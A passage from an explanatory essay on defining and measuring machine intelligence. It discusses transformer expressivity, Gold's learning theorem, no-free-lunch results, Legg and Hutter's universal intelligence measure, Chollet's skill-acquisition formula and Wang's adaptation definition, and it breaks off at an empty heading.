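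Counting doesn't help with the cups, because the result depends on the order of the moves. In the 1980s David Barrington showed that this problem is as hard as any that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve all of those problems, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a fixed-depth circuit can easily handle a^n b^n but cannot solve the cup problem, even though the cup problem is in the lowest level of the hierarchy. A fixed depth is enough when there are only four cups.

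The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. It can record the arrangement after each move, so each step needs only the last arrangement and the next move. In a second paper from 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a slightly modified transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

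More layers can also help. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can recognise every regular language if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For the cups, the network can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 moves take ten rounds. In another 2025 paper, they found that extra blank symbols, with no written working, do not take a transformer beyond circuits of fixed depth.

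These results describe what a transformer could compute with the right settings, which training may not find. For example, a circuit of fixed depth can tell whether a symbol appears an even number of times, but the transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained failed to learn a rule for this that worked on long strings.

### Learning a language and recognising it

The gap between using a rule and learning it also exists outside neural networks. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees strings from an unknown language one at a time, with every string eventually appearing. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on a correct one. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every regular language, even with unlimited time and memory.

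The proof needs only strings of a's:

1. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language, and also the infinite language that contains all strings of a's.
2. Show it the string a repeatedly. It must eventually guess that the language contains only a, since that might be true.
3. Start including aa as well, until it guesses that the language contains only a and aa. Then include aaa, and carry on in the same way.
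4. The learner will eventually see every string of a's, so the language is the infinite one. But it changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that language, which contradicts the first step.

Every language in this proof is on the lowest level of the hierarchy and easy to recognise. The learner fails because it has to consider too many possibilities and can find out that a guess was too narrow or too broad only by seeing more strings from the language. If it also sees strings labelled as not belonging, it can go through a list of grammars and keep the first that fits every example so far, which works even for context-sensitive languages. Narrowing the possibilities in advance can help just as much. A learner that considers only the two patterns from the animal experiments can choose between them after hearing AABB once.

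The same difference affects the comparison between the animals. The starlings learned from rewards which strings belonged to which pattern, while the tamarins heard only examples of one pattern before the test.

### Is a higher level a harder problem?

The hierarchy gives some odd results as a scale of difficulty. The set of chess positions from which White can force a win is finite and therefore regular. Matching a's with b's is a level higher, although a child can do it. Fitch and Friederici give the example of the Manhattan phone book, which is also regular but far too long for anyone to memorise.

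The levels don't match what people find difficult in language, either. In 1986 Emmon Bach and colleagues compared German sentences, whose verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, with Dutch sentences, whose verbs come in the same order as their nouns. A stack can pair up the German words but not the Dutch ones. Yet Dutch speakers understood their sentences better than German speakers did when the sentences had three verbs. Levels also vary within a single language. According to *Can a bird brain do phonology?*, all known rules about which sounds can follow one another in human languages are regular, while the rules for sentences are not.

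Ranking solvers by the highest level they reach works no better. A program of a few lines can check brackets that nest a thousand deep, while most people lose track of a sentence with three nested clauses. Few would call the program more intelligent, since checking brackets is all it can do. If we take memory limits into account, the program, the laptop it runs on and the person all have a finite number of states, so they all belong on the lowest level. If we give the person unlimited paper and the laptop unlimited memory, both move to the top.

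## How much should each problem count?

Neither how fast the work grows nor what kind of memory a problem needs gives a good scale for comparing solvers. Counting all problems equally would avoid having to decide whether chess matters more than Go, but it gives every solver the same score if the class of problems is wide enough.

### Counting every problem equally

Suppose red, blue and black berries are each either safe or poisonous as a kind, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner finds out whether the red and blue berries are safe and has to predict whether the black ones are. A learner called Same predicts that black berries are safe if blue ones are and poisonous if they aren't, while a learner called Opposite predicts the reverse.

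| Red | Blue | Same's prediction for black | Opposite's prediction for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | poisonous |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | safe |
| poisonous | safe | safe | poisonous |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | safe |

Each row covers two of the eight labellings, one where black berries are safe and one where they are poisonous. A learner can't tell these two apart, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one. Same, Opposite and the other 14 possible learners are therefore each right in four of the eight labellings. A learner that tosses a coin is right four times on average.

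This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the porridge will be tasty. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction methods. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. The methods therefore all have the same distribution of successes across the histories, and so the same average.

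Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. His reasoning implies that cross-validation, a common way to choose a learning method by testing each one on held-back data and keeping the best, would work just as well if researchers kept the worst.

The result depends on counting all labellings equally, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also points out. That amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each label separately. Even after a million kinds of berry had proved safe, the next kind would still have a 50% chance of being poisonous. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this in effect assumes that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners tie.

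The world doesn't look like a draw from such a lottery. Nearly all of the 2^10,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots look like static on an old television, but cameras hardly ever produce such pictures. The theorems still show that a learner has to favour some possibilities over others, and that its success depends on whether it favours the right ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this. Roughly, it multiplies how well the learner's guesses suit each possible labelling by the probability that the labelling is the true one, and adds up the results.

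Researchers disagree about whether one preference could suit all problems. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that a preference for simple patterns is enough for every interesting problem, meaning every problem with some structure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that people should choose a set of plausible hypotheses for each application and judge a learning method by how well it does given those hypotheses. If Lattimore and Hutter are right, a single weighting of problems might serve for all purposes. On Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view, the weights probably have to change with the purpose too.

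Equal weights also fail when the class of problems is infinite, because any positive weight shared by every problem adds up to an infinite total, and a weight of zero would mean that no problem counts.

One way to do without weights is to call one solver more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every problem and better on some. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this never happens if the class contains every computable environment, meaning anything a program could simulate that responds to a solver's actions and gives rewards. For any two solvers that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards only the first from the point where their actions diverge, and another that rewards only the second. Hutter's 2002 result that no solver beats his theoretical agent AIXI in this sense therefore also holds for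 a solver that does nothing.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Some problems must therefore count more than others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the most weight to the simplest ones. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

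Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, but a good player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

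V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, so the rewards in a game that goes on forever must dwindle. E is the set of all computable environments that meet this condition. They may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than they are.

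The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, just as Levin's universal search halves a program's share of time for each extra bit of length. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in 1,000, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. As in Levin's search, no program may be the beginning of another. This keeps the total weight from exceeding 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

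The formula specifies the five things that "ability to solve problems" leaves open. The problem class is E, the weighting is 2^(−K), the success criterion is total reward, and the resource budget is unlimited. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Preparation makes no difference either, since only the agent's behaviour affects its score.

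Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

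They add "on average" because a sensible choice can turn out badly. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th round an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, not knowing that the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. A game with such a trap takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it, so it counts for less.

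*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts measuring decisions across many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor does seem to be used in two ways here. It may be good advice for an agent that has to guess which environment it is in, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is most of what we mean by intelligence. Minsky's phrase "the ability to solve hard problems" suggests nearly the opposite.

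Legg and Hutter partly answer this by separating complexity from difficulty. A very complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, while a simple one can be very hard, since a few lines of code are enough to offer a reward for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. So their weighting doesn't exclude hard problems, but it doesn't give them extra weight for being hard.

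The formula ranks a few simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation does better, and one that also remembers the previous step does better still. Next comes an agent that looks two rewards ahead. It will climb a playground slide, which gives no reward, to get the larger reward of sliding down, while the others mostly rest at the bottom for a small reward. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the simplest agent that keeps a table, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue does badly in almost all the rest.

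### How the weights decide a comparison

In a version with only three environments, suppose that solvers A and B earn these rewards:

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Their scores are:

A = 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/64 ≈ 0.253

B = 0.4/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.227

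A scores higher overall, even though B does better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has more weight than the other two combined.

These complexities depend on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, compare this to a choice of programming language. If the machine resembles Lisp, a language built around lists, then environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs and more weight. If it resembles Prolog, a language for logic, environments with logical rules gain instead. Suppose another machine makes the second environment the simplest, so that the first two complexities change places:

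A = 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/64 ≈ 0.166

B = 0.4/8 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.289

Now B is well ahead, though neither solver has changed.

An environment's complexity can differ only by a limited amount between universal machines, because any of them can run an interpreter for any other. Switching machines adds at most the length of the interpreter, however complex the environment is. Legg and Hutter find this somewhat reassuring because they expect the interpreters for reasonable machines to be short. But the switch above changed each complexity by only one bit, and an interpreter of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

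### How far can the machine move the score?

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can move a solver's score across almost the whole scale. In one example, the right first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum, and any other leads to "hell", where it is always zero. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every solver that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other solver scores below 0.001.

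The same method can make the best solver fail. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. But AIXI has to take some first action, and another machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment in which that action permanently ends all reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while a solver that takes a different first action scores close to 1.

A second construction can favour any chosen program. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the solver does what the program would do, but sends the solver to hell the first time it does anything else. On a suitable machine of this kind, the program scores as close to the maximum as anyone wants, even if it does nothing. An AIXI built around such a machine will also follow the program, because it expects any departure to lead to hell, and may score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

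Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Hutter helped devise the measure. Still, they searched for the worst cases, and nobody would choose the heaven-and-hell machine to test anything. Explaining what is wrong with that machine is harder. Leaving 0.1% of the weight for all other environments makes the programs for those environments only about 10 bits longer, so the machine is not very far from an ordinary one by the usual standard.

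One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by imagining that universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and asking how often each machine would turn up in the long run. He found that the process never settles into stable frequencies. Without a natural choice of machine, a large difference between two scores may still mean something if it holds on every machine people have reason to use, but a small one, like A's lead over B, means very little.

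### Turning the definition into a test

The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. But this second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is no higher than that program's length. Ruling out a shorter one may require knowing which of the shorter programs never stop, which is the halting problem again.

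Legg and Hutter accept this because they were writing a definition, not a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every pattern, but if "random" meant passing some fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

An earlier test had already found a way round the problem. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. It asks people or machines to continue sequences of letters, much as IQ tests do, but grades each question by a version of complexity that also takes running time into account:

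Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps)

This complexity is essentially the logarithm of the time Levin's search needs to find the program, so a computer can calculate it by running the search. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two simpler sequences, one going backwards from a and the other going forwards from a in steps of two, so the next letter is g. The test uses only questions for which one explanation is much simpler than the rest, which also makes the choice of machine matter less.

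Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the C-test were intuitively reasonable. They mainly object that the test-taker only watches a sequence and never has to act or explore. Preparing the test also takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running over two trillion others.

Legg and Veness designed a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which avoids calculating each environment's complexity. It generates programs at random, one symbol at a time, and uses each as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to appear, so simple environments automatically get more weight, and an agent's AIQ is its average reward. The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran the rest twice, the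 second time with rewards and punishments reversed, so that acting at random scores zero.

They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 environments. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the programs ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracked the average reward for each action. Next came several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that also takes observations into account. An approximation of AIXI scored highest, though it did comparatively worse in shorter runs because it learns slowly. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order in which the environment sends its signals, made little difference.

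These results show that a usable test is possible, but they are weak evidence that it measures intelligence. It already seemed clear how the agents should rank, and the changes to the machine were small. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one language, BF.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program a related test, with small environments of three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning programs on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A definition that rated an ordinary adult equal to a program using a small table of numbers would have serious difficulty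 meeting Carnap's requirement of similarity.

### Is generality relative to the choice of tasks?

Majumdar argues that generality is undefined without a distribution over tasks, and he supports this view with several theorems about what happens when the distribution changes. He defines AGI by nine conditions, all of which depend on the distribution. One is breadth, which requires a system to reach a pass mark on all but a tolerated share of the tasks.

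Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, he picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, sets the pass marks between the two scores, and puts all the weight first on one task and then on the other. This shows that the weighting can matter, but only in a case that nobody would use to judge generality, because a system that can do a single task meets the condition for breadth under the first distribution. The proof also skips some of the conditions. For example, his condition on transfer requires earlier practice to improve the score, which one good result can't show. The theorem is probably true anyway, since it needs only one example, but A and B are better evidence that weights matter, because all three of their environments kept some weight and a change of one bit reversed the ranking.

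His fragility theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system fail. The proof doesn't support this. It moves a share η of the weight onto a task that the system fails, and it works only if η is larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose that rate is 5% and the system currently fails on 1% of tasks, by weight. After the change, its failure rate is:

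(1 − η) × 1% + η

If η is 1%, the system fails on 1.99% of tasks and still has the required breadth, which it loses only when η is a little over 4%. In general, moving a share η of the weight can't raise the failure rate by more than η, so a system with some margin keeps the required breadth under any change smaller than that margin. Majumdar's claim holds only for systems at the limit.

A third theorem concerns a system's average score under the least favourable distribution. With a finite list of tasks, this is its score on its worst task. B's worst score is 0.4 and A's is 0.2, so B ranks higher, and nobody has to agree on weights. But this method can't rank solvers on Legg and Hutter's class of environments, because one of those environments gives no reward whatever the solver does, so every solver's worst score is 0. Requiring a good score under every distribution also means requiring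 success at every task, which raises Majumdar's dilemma about universal problem solvers again.

Majumdar is right that generality depends on the weighting, but people can sometimes compare agents without agreeing on exact weights. A beats B only if the first environment has more than about 58% of the total weight. That environment had 64% on the first reference machine and 32% on the second. Anyone who thinks it deserves less than half can conclude that B is better without deciding anything else. People can also judge humans to be more general than Deep Blue without exact weights.

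### Simple problems or human ones?

One could weight problems by how often people meet them or how much people value solving them, instead of by simplicity. This would make the measure more relevant to people, but it would also make the measure depend on human circumstances and values, which weighting by simplicity avoids.

Weighting problems by simplicity gives almost no weight to most of what people want from an intelligent machine. If the shortest description of city driving takes 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, driving has a weight of roughly 10^−301. A perfect driver and a hopeless one would then have almost the same score, unless their driving reflected some wider ability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point, that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although AIXI would do better than Google's self-driving system at things unrelated to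 driving. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads and would presumably have to learn about them by trial and error.

If problems are weighted by human concerns, driving still counts, but the measure is no longer neutral. An octopus would do badly at tasks drawn from human life, however well it solved its own problems. A test designed for people can mislead even when applied to machines that people use. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote some simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. For humans, a few dozen questions can represent a much larger range of problems because different abilities tend to go together. But a program may be able to do nothing except answer the questions, so a test weighted by human concerns has to include far more of those problems directly.

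How often people face a problem is also different from how much they value solving it. Most people shop every week and never fight a fire, but they would not want a household robot that was excellent at shopping and useless in a fire. If problems are weighted by frequency, rare emergencies hardly count. Weighting them by value requires people to agree on what is valuable, and their answer will change over time. In 1900, people might have given a lot of weight to neat handwriting and handling horses.

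As a compromise, Legg and Veness suggest building a reference machine that resembles the real world. A machine with three-dimensional space and basic physics built in would need only short programs for many everyday situations, and ideally a problem's weight would match how likely an agent is to meet it. They used BF instead because such a machine would be much harder to develop. The weights would also still depend on human choices, though less visibly, because whoever decided whether to include roads, kitchens or chessboards would be deciding how much driving, cooking and chess count.

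## Does it matter how a system came by its ability?

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, two solvers could earn the same score in very different ways. In 2003, for example, simple programs matched people's IQ scores. Few people would call those programs as intelligent as the human test takers, so intelligence seems to involve more than results.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block gives the best-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He attacks the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

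McDermott (2013) describes Block's imaginary machine in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Its builders list every remark a judge could type, write one sensible reply to each, list every remark the judge could type next, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in this table and type out the stored reply. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge mentions the sunny weather and the machine answers that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying, the table has a reply for that pair of remarks. The table also has to include pauses, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

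This machine would converse as well as a person, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". In his view, all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He doesn't require a machine to think as humans do. He argues that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Psychologism excludes only some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies.

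### Does it help that nobody could build the table?

McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, this allows more than 10^738 opening remarks, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of these remarks are gibberish, but if ordinary English carries about one bit per character, about 2^500 (3 × 10^150) of them are normal. A table of responses to the physical world would be no easier to build. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, points out that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every response in advance.

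Whether this rescues the ability definition depends on its purpose. According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argued in 2009 that the table matters only if Turing meant to define thinking. Unlike a practical test, which has to work only in our world, a definition would have to hold in every possible world. Block was attacking a definition of this strict kind, so one imaginable exception is enough for his argument. An explication in Carnap's sense has to fit only most of the cases in which people have used the concept, and Wang wants a definition that can decide "all realistic situations", which would not include a table with more entries than there are atoms.

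However, the table is impossible only because it needs too much memory, so a definition with no resource budget can't exclude it. In the late 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size. This rules out a table for open-ended conversation, but complete tables exist for narrower classes of problems. Chess programmers have stored the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces, leaving aside castling. A program that consults this table plays those endings better than any grandmaster without working anything out.

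McDermott also questions whether the table would be unintelligent. Software engineers often speed up a program by storing results instead of recalculating them. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, they could in principle convert it automatically into a table of its replies, without anyone writing the replies. He argues that this faster version has "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan", and that anyone who calls the original program intelligent should say the same of the table.

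This weakens Block's claim that the intelligence must belong to the programmers, but it doesn't show that the table has any. Filling in the entries presumably requires working out what the model would say in each case, so the thinking could have happened then. The shorter lifespan also matters. Suppose somebody converts the method of numbering a maze's squares into a table of routes for all 2^180 ten-by-ten layouts. The table gives the same route as the method for every one of those mazes, but only the method can handle an eleven-by-eleven maze.

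### Trying every possibility

A lookup table saves time by using a huge amount of memory. Exhaustive search does the reverse, but Wang notes that people don't usually call it intelligent either. He adds that many people consider ordinary programs too rigid to be intelligent, whatever problems they can solve.

A resource budget excludes exhaustive search only when the problem is large. The party host's machine can try every guest list for 30 people in about a second, and that is well within any reasonable budget. The search seems to fall short because it doesn't use what it has already found. If every list that includes both Ann and Dan fails for the same reason, a host who notices this can skip a quarter of all the lists, but the program will still try each of them.

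This intuition isn't completely reliable, because trying everything can be sensible. Someone who has lost their keys in one of three drawers should open all three. But a person can decide when to search this way and when to look for a shortcut, while the program can only try everything.

### Buying skill

Builders can also produce ability by supplying a lot of knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that with unlimited amounts of either, experimenters can give a system any level of skill, which hides how well the system itself can generalise. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

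Chollet suggests that people treat a strong human chess player as intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a general ability that could have been used to learn other things. The same inference fails for a program whose builders put the chess knowledge in, because the program is only the product of their intelligence. On this account, the AI effect, in which critics stop calling a chess program intelligent once they see how it works, is partly the correction of a mistake. The critics had assumed that a machine could play well only by having the abilities a human player needs.

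### Chollet's formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

intelligence = the average, over all tasks T in the scope, of ω × θ × the sum over curricula C of p(C) × GD / (P + E)

The scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that the system can learn to do well enough. θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. Chollet accepts that ω is subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, for example, he would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. A curriculum is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.

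P and E stand for priors and experience. Chollet measures both against the length of the solution, which is the shortest program that does the task well enough. P is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. E is the relevant information the system receives during training, divided by the same length. Repeated information counts again only if the system hasn't yet absorbed it, so a slow learner can have an E above 1.

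Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. (Chollet describes it as the share explained, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, as his argument requires.) He illustrates it with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the very short rule "positive numbers are true" fits. The rule fails on a later point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When GD is high, the simplest behaviour that worked in training needs a lot of changes to work on new cases.

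In a simplified example with invented numbers, three programs, Quick, Slow and Primed, learn a new card game until they win 90% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Quick and Slow start with 100 of those bits, while Primed starts with 850 that its builder put in. Each practice game offers 15 relevant bits that the player hasn't yet absorbed. Quick absorbs them at once, but Slow misses or forgets so much that it needs more than four times as many games as Quick.

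For Quick and Slow, suppose that the simplest strategy that fits the practice games leaves 400 bits of the solution missing, and that further practice doesn't change this. For Primed, it leaves only 60. If ω and θ are both 1 and all three programs always reach the required level, their scores are:

| Program | Practice games | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
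| Slow | 260 | 0.10 | 3.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Primed | 10 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All three play equally well. Primed needed the least practice but scores lowest, because its builder had already worked out most of what it needed to play. Quick and Primed have the same P + E, so their scores differ only because of GD. Primed's GD is lower because it had little left to work out. Block's machine, which starts with every reply it will ever need, would have a GD and a score close to 0.

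Because the formula averages over the scope, a system that can learn only one game could outscore a person who learns a thousand tasks slightly less efficiently. Chollet avoids this problem by comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, but then the formula measures efficiency and leaves out breadth. The formula also counts learning strategies as prior knowledge, because P covers the whole initial system, including its method of learning. Chollet, however, thinks that good learning strategies are part of intelligence and that a test shouldn't penalise them.

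### Is the mathematics sound?

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems and calls the formalism "not even sound in a sense".

His specific complaint is about the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Changing the language can add an arbitrarily large constant to these lengths. Suppose a task's GD is 1/100 in one language, which means it needs almost no generalisation. In a second language, where each length is a million bits greater, the same task's GD is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

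The arithmetic is right, but the second language is about as contrived as the heaven-and-hell machine that Leike and Hutter used against universal intelligence. It might, for example, require every program to start with a million useless bits. If the constant is only 100 bits, GD in the card game rises from 400/1,000 to 500/1,100, or from 0.40 to about 0.45. The same difference could change one of Legg and Hutter's weights by a factor of about 10^30. Chollet's ratio is therefore much more stable when solutions are long compared with the constant. It still needs a fixed language, and somebody could hide preparation in that language, for instance by including a command that plays the card game.

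Gurevich argues that even if researchers agreed on one suitable language, the lengths would still be uncomputable, and no program could estimate them all to within a fixed margin of error. This is the more serious problem in practice, because nobody can then calculate P, E or GD exactly for a person or a neural network. Chollet recommends a simpler comparison, in which researchers choose systems with the same scope and similar priors, fix a level of skill, and see which system needs the least experience to reach it. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to make this comparison. It doesn't need the formula, and Gurevich thinks the approach doesn't really depend on its mathematics, so the lack of theorems counts against the formula more than against the idea.

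Chen criticises the idea itself, arguing that it would make people less intelligent as they grow up, because studies show that children learn better than adults. Whether this follows depends on which tasks are in scope, since children may pick up a language more easily but would struggle to learn accounting. He also imagines one student who learns quickly up to 90% and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Fixing θ settles which student counts as more intelligent, but the answer may depend on the θ that researchers choose. His last objection is that the definition assumes unlimited data, but this reverses Chollet's argument.

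### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang puts even less weight on results. His definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", applies only to systems that have limited processing power, face time pressure, and are open to tasks that nobody prepared them for. According to Chen, a survey of experts and AI engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis found more support for this definition than for any of eight others, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

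Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adjust based on experience, whether or not it succeeds. A shopkeeper who orders extra umbrellas after three wet summers is adapting even if the fourth summer is dry. Wang sees the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", as a sorting program does. He accepts that a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient when its surroundings hardly change, so on his view the less intelligent system can be the better choice.

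Chen objects that definitions based on adaptation are too broad, because bacteria adapt and some viruses can infect several species. Wang avoids part of this objection by counting only changes that occur within one system's lifetime and depend on its own experience, which excludes evolution. Thórisson wants to separate intelligence from evolution more clearly and proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", which requires an intelligent system to be able to accept arbitrary extra conditions, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or finishing them before noon, and to invent such conditions for itself.

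The human immune system arguably meets Wang's definition, because it learns to recognise a new virus during a person's lifetime, with limited resources and no advance knowledge of the virus. It doesn't meet Thórisson's, because nobody can make it work to a deadline. The table shows how the definitions classify this and other cases.

| Case | Plain ability | Chollet | Wang | Thórisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
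| Block's table of replies | Intelligent | Close to 0 | Not intelligent, since it never changes | Not intelligent |
| A program that tries every guest list | Intelligent, for short lists | Close to 0, since its builder supplied the whole method | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Slow, compared with Quick | Equal | Slow is less intelligent | Both qualify if they learn under real limits | Both qualify only if they can also take on extra conditions |
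| A learner that adjusts sensibly but fails when the world changes | Not intelligent at that task | No credit if it never reaches the required skill | Intelligent | Intelligent, if it can take on extra conditions |
| The immune system | Intelligent, if fighting infection counts as a problem | Some credit, if fighting infection is in the scope | Arguably intelligent | Not intelligent |

A learner that fails is the hardest case for Wang's definition. Judging a learner by its attempts is fair to one that had bad luck, but an observer who sees only the failure can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a poor one. Chollet's definition is easier to test because it still requires the system to become good at something.

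### Who gets the credit for a tool?

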